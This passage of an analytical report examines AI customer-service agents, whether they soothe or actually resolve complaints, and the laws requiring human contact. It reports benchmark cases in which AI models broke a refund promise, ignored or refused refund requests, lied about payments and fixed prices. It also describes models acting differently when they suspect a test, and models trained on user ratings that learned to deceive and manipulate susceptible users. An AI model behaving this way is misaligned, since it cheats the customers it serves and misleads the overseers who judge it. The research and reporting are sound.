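Either pacification or a better machine could explain a lasting fall in complaints. Saying "I've lost my SIM card" is easier than listening to nine options. When the system misheard people, they complained more and asked for humans more often, which suggests that how well it worked mattered a good deal. The company didn't vary how soothing the voice was, so the study can't separate the two explanations. *Does Customers’ Emotion toward Voice-based Service AI Cause Negative Reactions?* (2022) reports that callers' emotions towards a voice AI affected whether they complained. But the emotions may not have been the cause,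 because a system that fails both annoys callers and gives them something to complain about.

Field experiments with newer systems have mostly focused on efficiency. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised trial that Alibaba ran on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. An AI agent handled standard cases, and workers could step in. How much the workers helped depended on how the AI had failed, when they stepped in and how much effort they then made. In another Alibaba experiment, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), AI assistance cut response times by about 12% for one group of workers, with no detectable change in how many of their customers soon came back. Neither trial compared soothing replies with plain ones.

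### Simulated complaints in October 2026

The most detailed evidence on how language models handle complaints comes from a simulation in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026). The simulation used 2,500 cases based on complaints that customers posted on X about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride and delivery services. One language model played the customer, who knew the whole story but revealed it gradually. Another played the service agent, who saw only a summary and the company's record. The agent could offer a refund, compensation for losses, or up to $200 in goodwill vouchers or credit.

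A third model, OpenAI's GPT-5, then scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on how well the agent treated the customer, how clear and credible the process was, and whether the outcome was fair. The overall score is the average of the three. Ng and colleagues also recorded "agreement", meaning that the customer accepted the handling and stopped seeking further action. These are the results for the retail cases:

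| Agent | Overall score | Agreement | Average goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.73 | 97% | $26.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.68 | 86% | $25.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.30 | 94% | $41.90 |
| GPT-4o | 3.02 | 78% | $30.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.85 | 59% | $28.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.67 | 82% | $11.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.46 | 52% | $29.70 |

Llama's customers agreed far more often than Gemini's, although Llama got a lower overall score and offered less than half as much goodwill. The same was true in all five industries. Llama's conversations were also longer, averaging about ten turns to Gemini's eight. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from an agent that persuades customers to agree. There might be an innocent explanation, since the goodwill figures leave out refunds and compensation, but the judge also rated Llama's outcomes as less fair than Gemini's.

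Ng and colleagues distinguish "engagement maintenance" from "resolution advancement". An agent maintains engagement by responding to the customer's concerns and managing her frustration so that she doesn't leave. It advances resolution by finding out what is still wrong and moving towards an outcome she can accept. An agent needs to do both, because it can't help a customer who has left. But the researchers found that agents could keep a conversation going for many turns with little progress.

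In one of the paper's examples, a hotel customer's booking had vanished from the website, and he wanted to know why. GPT-5 apologised, offered $30 he hadn't asked for and promised an answer within two business days. It then asked him, one question at a time, about his card, the type of room, how often he had clicked, the subtotal and whether he had received any notifications. He said he didn't want "a long back-and-forth". After nine messages he agreed to wait for the update, and the conversation ended. The paper counts this as agreement because he accepted a reasonable next step. Whether he gets redress or has only been pacified depends on whether the hotel finds the fault and tells him.

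The simulation can't show which of these would happen, because there is no real hotel to investigate anything. It also makes promises unusually effective, because the simulated customer is instructed to treat any clear promise as a commitment by the company and not to keep asking for confirmation. Real customers who have been let down before are presumably less trusting, as the Uber riders were by their third apology.

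Agents also used money to end conversations early. In 92% of cases, Qwen3-32B made its first goodwill offer in its opening reply, when the customer had told about a fifth of their story. DeepSeek did so in 31% of cases. Most models offered more for serious failures than for trivial ones. When agents had the full story from the start, they scored better on all three measures and offered somewhat more. A quick voucher may therefore be worth less than what the customer would have got if the agent had asked more questions first.

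Soothing didn't always work, as with two customers who kept asking for something specific. One, a 71-year-old wheelchair user, complained that a driver had refused to help him and insulted him. DeepSeek apologised repeatedly and gave him a $50 credit, but it would not refund the fare or confirm that the driver would stop taking accessible rides during the review. He ended by saying he would go to the regulators and the public. Qwen offered the other customer $50, then $200, then $300, then $200 again, and she left to dispute the charge with her bank.

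The paper's training experiment gives a small hint of how a firm could pacify customers by accident. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,125 good replies, and then on 1,018 pairs of replies with the better one marked. Over both stages, its overall score rose from 2.95 to 3.58. But in the second stage, its score for how it treated customers rose from 3.39 to 3.69 and agreement rose from 91% to 96%, while its score for fair outcomes fell from 3.68 to 3.60. That drop is about the size of the usual variation between runs, so it may mean nothing. Still, a firm that trained only on agreement would have no reason to notice if outcomes got worse.

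The scores seem reasonably reliable. GPT-5's ratings correlated at about 0.8 with those of human judges on 200 conversations, and experienced service workers rated the simulated customers' realism at an average of 4.1 out of 5. GPT-5 played the customer, one of the agents and the judge, but it also did well when other models judged. The study didn't compare the models with human agents. Most of the models were old by late 2026. Newer ones may ask better questions, but they may also be better at calming people, and the simulation doesn't show which skill improves faster.

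### How much soothing does on its own

The evidence that soothing alone lowers complaints is weak. Only the eBay experiment randomised an apology and measured whether people withdrew a complaint. About 120 customers received the apology, so the 44.8% withdrawal rate is accurate to within roughly nine percentage points, and some unknown number of those withdrawals were due to the explanation or would have happened anyway. Even so, soothing probably works on some customers for a short time, because they lose nothing by dropping a complaint and at least some people probably respond to kindness.

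There is no good measurement of how long the calming effect lasts. At Uber, any benefit from words alone disappeared within a few weeks, though that benefit was in customers' spending rather than their mood. Even a short effect may be enough for a firm, because an eBay buyer who softened for five minutes could permanently delete her rating, and a customer who stays calm until a 30-day returns period ends may lose her claim.

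The best guess is that warmth without a remedy works on customers who are only mildly annoyed or who mainly wanted someone to listen. It seems to work less well on angry customers, at least when it comes from a bot that doesn't solve the problem. At Uber, apologies did worse after moderately late trips than after slightly or extremely late ones. Halperin and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that riders are surest the company is to blame when the delay is moderate, but the pattern was clearest for apologies that came with a coupon. The eBay apology worked equally well whatever the buyer had paid, but most of the goods were cheap, so the result may not hold for a $1,000 claim.

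A firm could settle much of this cheaply. When it was about to refuse a claim, it would randomly send the customer either a plain, accurate refusal or an equally accurate one with a lot of sympathy. Both groups would have the same easy route to a human. The firm would count how many customers in each group complained again within three months, and call a sample to ask whether they thought the matter was closed. If 30% of those who got the plain refusal would normally complain again, about 1,250 customers in each group would give a good chance of detecting a fall to 25% among those who got the sympathetic one. Even the smallest company that Castellanos and colleagues studied handled several times that many conversations a month.

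## What AI agents do with complaints when scored on something else

In the cases so far, people decided how a firm treated complaints, even if all they did was set a target and keep whatever helped meet it. An AI agent that runs a whole business could arrive at the same tactics by itself. Andon Labs, a company that has AI models run simulated and real businesses, has collected a good deal of evidence on this, more or less as a by-product of other tests.

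### A simulated year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It finds suppliers online, orders stock by email, fills the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon tells the model that it will be judged at the end "solely on your bank account balance."

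Unhappy customers can write in at any time to demand refunds, and every refund lowers the balance. Sales depend on things like price, weather, season and day of the week. A second version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several models' machines at the same location. The models can email and trade with each other, but Andon scores each one separately.

Epoch AI, an independent research group, describes Vending-Bench 2 as a measure of whether an agent can run a business reliably over a very long task. The test wasn't designed to study complaints, though Andon lists refund demands among the simulation's difficulties, along with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries.

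### The refund record

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which Andon tested in February 2026, promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to send it. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, the model's review of the year listed "Refund Avoidance" as a successful strategy that had "saved hundreds of dollars over the year". The promise was deliberate pacification, since Opus 4.6 chose to keep the money.

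Its successor Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. Opus 4.7 paid none of them, and GPT-5.5 paid them all.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says earlier Claude models lied about paying refunds. It reports no such deception from Opus 4.8, although the model still joined price-fixing agreements. Andon's staff read the model's "reasoning", the text it writes before acting, and concluded that it mostly behaved well to avoid being penalised. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had more often given ethical reasons.

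The improvement didn't last. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 across six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), with no clear penalty. It kept ignoring requests after judging one complaint legitimate. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 had stopped fixing prices but still refused refunds, and that Grok 4.7 refused most of them.

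| Model | Refund requests | Average final balance, playing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke a promise to pay $3.50 and praised avoiding refunds | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Paid none | $10,937 |
| GPT-5.5 | Paid all | $7,524 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Paid $8.54 in six Arena runs | $11,182 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Paid $655 in the Arena | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused them | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | Refused most | $10,537 |

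Some agents find these tactics without anyone suggesting them. The tactics are easy to find, since anyone told to maximise a bank balance will notice that refunds reduce it. Models differ in whether they act on this, and ability alone doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were both capable of working out that a refund costs money.

Openly refusing a refund can be reasonable if the operator doubts the complaint. A vending machine owner, for example, can rarely inspect the chocolate bar a customer complains about. But doubt doesn't excuse ignoring the customer's emails, or promising her a refund and not paying it.

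### Who won, and what refusing was worth

Opus 5 made more than GPT-5.6 Sol in the single-player test, but GPT-5.6 Sol won in the Arena, where it was also the one paying refunds. Andon Labs lists Opus 5's single-player average as $11,181.87, compared with $9,619 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Press accounts are confusing about who won. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182 in a year of "competitive" operation, and later in the same article that GPT-5.6 Sol won.

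In the table, the models that refused refunds mostly made more money than the two that paid, but the refunds were far too small to explain the difference. If both refund totals cover the same six Arena runs, GPT-5.6 Sol paid about $109 a run and Opus 5 paid $1.42. Matching GPT-5.6 Sol would have cost Opus 5 about $108 a run, or 1% of its average earnings when playing alone. The leaderboard gives a margin of $2,094 either side of that average, so nobody could tell from the scores whether Opus 5 had paid.

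Opus 4.6 thought it had saved hundreds of dollars. Even $500 would be about 6% of its $8,018 balance and well below the $1,367 margin.

Buying stock cheaply matters much more. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted, and that in one run Opus 4.8 sent more than $9,000 to a supplier selling an overpriced "membership". Opus 4.8 did badly because it was gullible and let its machine run empty, not because it was honest with customers. GPT-6 Astra has the highest balance in Andon's September results, $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied.

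The tactic was therefore close to worthless, but several models used it anyway. This is a little worrying because it suggests that a model may not need much of a reason to ignore complaints. A firm also can't rely on its financial results to reveal the tactic. If a vending business discovered that it had ignored every complaint for a year, it could pay them all with little effect on its profits.

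### Profit orders, missing penalties and simulated customers

One could object that the models were following instructions, since Andon told them to maximise a bank balance, in some versions by doing "whatever it takes", and a person can bluff in a board game without being a liar. But GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same task and paid refunds. A decent employee told to make money wouldn't take it as permission to commit fraud. Real firms usually give their agents more rules than this, though a customer service agent scored mainly on containment is in a fairly similar position.

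Another objection is that refusing refunds had almost no consequences in the simulation. A real customer can dispute the charge with her bank, post a photo of the mouldy sandwich or buy her lunch elsewhere. In the Arena, customers almost always chose the cheapest option, so a bad reputation probably lost a machine few sales. Complaints to management got an automatic reply that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and nobody ever intervened, according to TechRepublic. The objection is fair if Vending-Bench is taken to represent ordinary shops, but the simulation more closely resembles the firms that Dukes and Zhu expect to treat complaints worst, whose customers have no alternative.

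The models also often identified their environment as a simulation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If that was its real reason, it might have paid a real person. Andon suspects this reason was partly a rationalisation, because the model called price-fixing unethical "even in a simulation" but later in the run considered doing it under another name.

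Telling a model that it is being tested can also make it behave better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested a newer Claude model in an environment built to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The study took a couple of days and covered only one environment, but it means that a clean record in a simulation isn't very reassuring either.

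Fable 5.2 spent its year with the vending machine wondering whether it was being tested, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on Andon's findings. It remembered details of the benchmark's paper, including that each product had a reference price and a base level of sales. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. It placed small orders, bargained weakly and came 12th. A model that knows the sales formula can work out that ignoring complaints won't reduce sales, or it can decide that the examiners are watching how it handles them. In either case, we learn little from its behavior about how it would treat someone who had really lost $3.50.

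Tests with real customers would settle the matter, and Andon Labs has started running them. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models set up and ran real businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each of the 15 businesses started with $1,000 and all lost money. One, which sold funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. The leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, lost the least, an average of $89 a business, but sold nothing. The rules required easy refunds, which was responsible but means the test can't show what the models would have done if left to decide. There also can't have been many complaints with so few sales.

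### Training on customers' approval

Vending-Bench puts the score in the agent's instructions. A firm can also build a score into training by rewarding whatever replies customers like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models to earn positive feedback from simulated users, in settings that included booking travel and giving personal advice.

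The models, trained on user ratings, learned to manipulate and deceive. For instance, when a booking failed, a model could learn to say that it had gone through, because the user gave her rating before finding out. In some experiments only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, and the models learned to identify them while treating everyone else properly. In that case, the average satisfaction score would hardly change, and someone reading a random sample of chats would probably see nothing wrong. Using another model to filter out bad replies during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

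These were small models and simulated users, and both are now dated. But a milder problem appeared in a real product soon afterwards. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Ng and colleagues' training experiment showed fainter signs of the same problem.

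A firm that trained its support agent on answers to "Did that answer your question?" would be running much the same experiment on its customers. Counting the customers who say yes is a reasonable way to measure solved problems, as long as the agent isn't learning how to get them to say it.

### An agent scored on its statements

The best counterexample is an agent that now answers real customers' questions about a referral programme, which pays them bonuses for inviting friends. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes how T-Tech, a technology company, trained it.

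Training an agent to imitate past replies from human staff, the obvious method, can teach it to state things it can't check, because staff can see records that the agent can't. If an employee checks a customer's file and tells her that her bonus is due on Friday, the agent learns to tell other customers the same thing. The researchers had a checking program split 2,760 past replies into 8,680 statements of fact (which the paper calls "claims") and look for support in the rules and records available to the agent. The program could fully verify 74.8% of the statements, and only 54.8% of the replies had nothing unresolved. The failures also showed editors and developers which rules or records were missing.

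The agent's training then rewarded each reply according to

$$R = \min\bigl(1,\; p\,(0.3 + 0.7c) + r\bigr) \times w_{\text{rule}} \times w_{\text{traj}}$$

Here *p* is precision, which measures how well the evidence the agent looked up supports what it says. Coverage, *c*, measures how much of the employee's verified information the reply includes, adjusted for whether the reply addresses what the customer wanted. The small bonus *r* encourages the agent to look things up. The two *w* factors reduce the reward when the agent breaks the firm's rules for replies, misses the point, or produces output that is too long or malformed.

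Excluding the bonus and penalties, a fully supported reply that covers half of the employee's information scores 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65. A reply that covers all of it but supports only half of its own statements scores 0.5. An accurate reply that includes none of the employee's information scores 0.3.

The reward had to include both coverage and precision. When the researchers rewarded coverage alone, an AI judge flagged 76.7% of the text answers for unsupported statements, contradictions or broken rules. Rewarding precision alone cut this to 24.8%, but the share of responses that met the customer's need fell from 86.8% to 61.8%, since the agent could score well by saying safe things. With the final reward, the judge flagged 8.6% of answers and found that 71.5% of responses met the need. GPT-5.5, without this training, met the need in 86% of responses, but the judge flagged twice as many of its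 answers. The new agent was therefore more accurate but somewhat less helpful, at least on this benchmark of hard cases that the old bot had passed to staff.

T-Tech first tested several versions over nine days, randomly assigning 19,118 customers among them. The version trained to imitate GPT-5.5's answers closed 82.2% of conversations without a human, and the version trained with the reward closed 84.4%. A manager looking only at those rates would have seen little difference between the two. But experts who read samples of the conversations found critical errors in 3.1% of those handled by the imitation-trained version and 0.9% of those handled by the reward-trained version.

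A third version was also rewarded for following staff's standard answers. A judge calibrated against human ratings preferred its style to the final version's in 74.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but this third version closed only 78.6% of conversations and made critical errors in 2.8%.

The chosen agent then went up against T-Tech's existing scripted bot for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations on each side:

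| Measure | Scripted bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a human | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewed interactions with at least one consultation error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

Staff time per customer also fell by 30.4%. A separate review of 722 segments of the agent's conversations found critical errors in 0.7%, below the researchers' 5% limit for deployment.

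### What the trial leaves unmeasured

The first row of the table is a containment rate, and the researchers say that "closure does not necessarily mean resolution". The new agent kept about 175 more of every 1,000 conversations away from staff. The trial doesn't show how many of those customers got what they needed and how many gave up.

The fall in repeat contacts is encouraging, but hiding the button also lowered that rate in the made-up shop. The fall in the error rate is much better evidence, because merely wearing people out would not make a bot more accurate.

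Staff time supports the same conclusion. The share of conversations reaching a human fell by nearly half, from 36.7% to 19.2%, while staff time fell by less than a third. If customers in both groups started about as many conversations, the cases that still reached staff took roughly a third longer on average. This would be expected if the agent had taken over the easy questions and left the hard ones.

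A satisfaction survey would probably miss the people who gave up. T-Tech could instead use its records to compare how many eligible customers in each group eventually received their bonus.

That matters because some of these conversations are claims. Most people who ask about a referral programme want information, but a customer who invited a friend without using the right link may be asking for money that the firm would rather keep. The agent can look up records but can't pay anyone. If the records wrongly show that she doesn't qualify, a polite answer repeating the error is fully supported by the agent's sources and can earn the maximum reward. The rules also reflect the firm's interests. One forbids telling an invited customer how much the person who invited her will get, and the training penalised the agent for revealing it.

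### What the agent gains when a customer gives up

In Vending-Bench, the agent keeps $3.50 when a customer gives up on a $3.50 refund. In Williams and colleagues' training, the agent earns the same reward whether a customer has a ticket or wrongly believes that her booking went through. T-Tech's reward depends on what the agent said and what it had looked up, not on what the customer does afterwards, so training gives the agent no reason to learn to tire customers out or cheer them up.

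Customers' behaviour did affect T-Tech's choice between versions, because it was looking for the one that closed the most conversations. A version that drove people away would have had an advantage, as long as its critical errors stayed under 5%. With three in-house versions to choose from, this probably made little difference. A firm that repeated this selection every month would be in the same position as the chatbot team that kept whatever raised deflection, except that it would have experts reading the conversations.

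The scoring may not explain the whole difference between the two cases. T-Tech's agent had no money to withhold, while Andon's models had a year's takings and were told to increase them. GPT-5.5 also paid refunds, which shows that a model can behave well under a bad scoring rule.

Scoring statements would not have caught everything that happened at the vending machine either. It would penalise an agent for telling a customer that it had paid her when its records showed no payment. But Opus 5 ignored emails, and an agent that doesn't reply makes no false statements. T-Tech dealt with part of this problem by limiting the reward for failing to answer when an answer was due. For a refund, the score would also have to include whether the firm owed the customer money and whether she got it.

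## What pushes firms back towards solving problems

A shop that ignores a valid $40 claim over a kettle keeps the money, but the customer can buy her next kettle elsewhere, take the shop to court or write to a regulator. Any of these can make solving the problem cheaper for the shop than ignoring it. They work only if somebody with power over the shop learns about the claim, and a bot that makes people give up tends to prevent that.

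### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways customers respond when a firm gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. When customers leave, the firm loses money but doesn't learn why. Customers who complain tell it what went wrong, but complaining takes effort, and people are more willing to make that effort if they feel some loyalty to the firm or can't easily leave.

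Hirschman thought competition sometimes fails to correct bad service. One of his starting points was Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The shippers who cared most about quality switched to lorries, so the railways lost the customers who would have complained loudest. He also pointed out that if all the firms in a market have the same fault, each one loses unhappy customers to its rivals and picks up theirs. If every phone company makes customers go through the same sort of bot before they reach staff, customers may keep switching without any company losing business overall.

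Claes Fornell and Birger Wernerfelt turned Hirschman's idea into advice for firms in *Defensive Marketing Strategy by Customer Complaint Management* (1987). An unhappy customer who says nothing may simply leave, while one who complains gives the firm a chance to keep her. Keeping her is often cheaper than advertising for a replacement. Firms should therefore encourage unhappy customers to complain, up to the point where handling the complaints costs too much. In their model, a firm can gain by giving a complainant compensation worth more than its profit on the product.

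A simplified version shows when this works. Let *m* be the future profit from a customer who stays, and *k* the amount by which a refund raises her chance of staying. Paying a $40 claim through an automated agent, at Gartner's median cost, is worthwhile if

$$k \times m > 40 + 1.84$$

If the refund raises her chance of staying from 40% to 80%, she has to be worth about $105 in future profit for it to pay for itself. That is a lot to expect from someone who buys a kettle every six years, but not from a bank or phone customer. If she can't leave, *k* is close to zero, so the refund never pays for itself and the theory of profitable hassle applies.

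The firm also has to know roughly what *k* is, but deflection hides it. When a customer gives up on the bot and closes her account months later, the firm records an assumed resolution and then an unexplained cancellation. A subscription business could compare cancellation rates between customers who confirmed that the bot had helped and customers who went quiet. The two groups will differ in other ways, but a large gap should worry the firm.

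### Klarna brings people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of its customer service chats. It said that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff. Repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and the average time to resolve a problem had dropped from 11 minutes to under two. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its 2024 profit.

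These are better measures than a deflection rate, but none of them showed the problem. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely on flexible hours so that customers could always reach a person. The 2024 figures could all have been accurate, because customers who give up can improve the repeat-contact rate and may never answer the satisfaction survey.

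Klarna kept using AI, though people often tell this story as if the company had abandoned it. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. It expanded the automation and made it easier to bypass, which is close to what critics of deflection usually ask for.

The case is only weak evidence for Fornell and Wernerfelt's argument. Klarna's customer numbers were growing, so there was no obvious exodus. The company also had good reason to reassure people about its service, because it was preparing to list its shares in New York, which it did in September 2025. Klarna didn't publish the evidence behind Siemiatkowski's judgement, so it isn't clear whether customers' complaints, lost business or something else changed his mind.

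### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff keep them.

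The bank's own number should have raised doubts. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week supply 1,710 hours of labour, so 2,000 calls would fill that time only if each took about 51 minutes. If calls averaged ten minutes, the bot had saved about 333 hours, or roughly nine jobs. The bank may have expected calls to fall further, or these staff may have had other duties, but a count of missing calls was a poor basis for the decision. The count also didn't measure whether the 2,000 callers had got what they wanted.

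Employees exposed the mistake because they could see the queue. They had an interest in keeping their jobs, but their account of the overtime could still be checked. The union could dispute the dashboard figures in 2025 because the bank still had plenty of human agents. A firm that automates most of its service will have fewer people who can notice such mistakes.

Doctorow (2026), in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, argues that, with few exceptions, a company that replaces a person with AI doesn't care whether the job is done well. That is too strong, since T-Tech tested its agent for errors before putting it into service and Klarna went back to hiring. But the two reversals are a biased sample too, because reporters have much less to write about when a company makes its service worse and leaves it that way.

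### Saying you would switch

Surveys probably overstate how many customers would leave a company over automated service. In Gartner's December 2023 survey, 64% of customers said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, and 53% said they would consider moving to a competitor if they learned that a company was going to. But considering a move is easier than making one, and people who overestimate how readily they will complain probably also overestimate how readily they will switch. Companies that sell customer service software also publish polls like this, and alarming results about other companies' bots help them sell their own.

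Spending records are better evidence. Halperin and colleagues estimated that Uber riders spent 5–10% less after a badly late trip than similar riders whose trips went well. So customers do punish bad service without telling anyone. But these riders were reacting to the late trip, not to how Uber handled complaints about it. To measure the effect of a bad bot, a firm would have to give a randomly chosen group of customers an easy route to a person, then compare their spending with that of other customers over the next year. Large firms routinely run such experiments, so the lack of published results is probably due more to secrecy than to difficulty.

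### A chatbot's promise in court

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Before booking his flights, he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the bot linked to, didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay him the difference.

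He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal wrote that the airline was in effect arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument and found Air Canada negligent in letting the bot mislead him. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

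Moffatt's conversation would have counted as a success on nearly every measure of the bot's performance. He got a clear answer, believed it and bought his ticket. The failure appeared only when he applied for the money, and he could prove it because he had kept a screenshot.

The decision gives firms a reason to stop their bots from inventing policies, but little reason to care about customers who get no answer at all. If a bot only asks for the order number five times, the customer has no broken promise to sue over. Even when a bot makes a false promise, the damages deter firms only mildly, because few customers pursue a claim as far as Moffatt did. If one misled customer in 100 wins C$650.88, the airline pays an average of C$6.51 per misled customer. The bad publicity in newspapers around the world probably mattered more to Air Canada than the money.

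### What an ombudsman sees

Ombudsmen are easier to use than courts, and some make it more expensive for a firm to fight a small claim than to pay it. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is free for consumers. In 2024-25 it gave each firm three free cases and charged £650 for every further one, whoever won. A bank that had used up its free cases would save money by paying a £40 claim instead of defending it. This mainly helps customers who know to mention the ombudsman.

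The British rules also cover firms that don't reply. A bank or insurer generally has eight weeks to give a complainant its final answer. After that she can go to the ombudsman even if it hasn't replied, so a customer worn down by a bot doesn't need a formal refusal. But the firm must have recognised her complaint as one, and a bot may fail to do that.

An ombudsman sees evidence that a firm's dashboard leaves out. It reads the customer's account alongside the firm's records, decides who was right, and can compare one bank with another. The Financial Ombudsman Service finds for the consumer in about a third of its cases. In many of those, the firm had already rejected the complaint and closed the file. A firm could test its definition of "resolved" by checking how its software classified the original contact in each case it lost.

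Complaints to an ombudsman still leave out everyone who gave up earlier. If a firm's bot gets better at deterring people, fewer of them reach the ombudsman, and the firm's record there may improve. Card disputes are a partial exception. A customer who paid by card can often ask her bank to reverse the payment, and the bank runs that process. The shop's bot can discourage her, but it can't block a dispute she files through her banking app.

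### Complaints written by AI

Customers can now use AI too, which makes complaining easier. Suppose a chatbot drafts their letters and works out where to send them, saving each customer in the refund example $10 of hassle. The share who persist rises from 64% to 84%, and the shop pays out $26,880 instead of $20,480, which exactly reverses the effect of the extra half hour on hold.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimated that by late 2024 AI had helped write about 18% of the text in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. *Large Language Models Can Enhance Persuasion Through Linguistic Feature Alignment* (Shin and Kim, 2024) found that complaints to the bureau that were probably written with AI were more likely to get relief. This may be partly because people who use AI are better at complaining in other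 ways, but in the researchers' experiments, editing a complaint with ChatGPT made readers more willing to compensate the writer.

Neither result shows that AI has increased the number of complaints, since many of these people might have written anyway. The Financial Ombudsman Service did receive more than 300,000 complaints in 2024-25, far more than the year before, but much of the increase came from car finance disputes and from firms that bring claims in bulk. AI probably does increase the number of complaints, and by a growing amount. This could also do some harm, because an ombudsman with twice as many letters and the same staff will take longer to resolve each one, and delay also deters people from complaining.

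### Giving customers a right to a person

Lawmakers have mostly responded to bad bots by requiring firms to provide a human.

| Rule | Firms covered | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's Act 10/2025 | Basic services of any size; other large firms selling to consumers | A person by phone on request; claims resolved in 15 business days | Compliance due 27 December 2026 |
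| California's AB 1609 | Revenue of at least $500 million | A person within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU rules on distance selling of financial services | Firms selling financial services online or by phone | A person on request, mainly before the sale | Countries putting them into force |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Firms selling to EU consumers | A human contact, among many other duties | Proposed 11 November 2026 |
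| US telecoms proposal | Phone, cable, satellite and related internet services | Limits on foreign call centres | Proposed March 2026 |

California's law got looser on its way through the legislature. In March, the Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised a version that gave firms five minutes to connect a customer to a person. The California Assembly's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) says the April version asked for a "good faith effort" to do so within 15 minutes during a ten-hour business day. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* describes a later draft that let firms offer an appointment within an hour instead. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) reports that the final law allows the appointment to be up to one business day away.

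CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter from the state's chamber of commerce and its allies, warned, fairly, that the law would raise costs for firms and consumers and might worsen service. In the made-up shop, putting the button back cost $1,350 a week and solved 80 more problems, or about $17 each. That is good value for recovering $40 owed to a customer, but poor value for answering a question about opening hours. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) acknowledged that bots answer routine questions quickly and cheaply, but expressed more concern about people stuck in "chatbot purgatory" over debts, disputed charges or healthcare. The law requires firms to supply a person for routine questions as well as for these problems.

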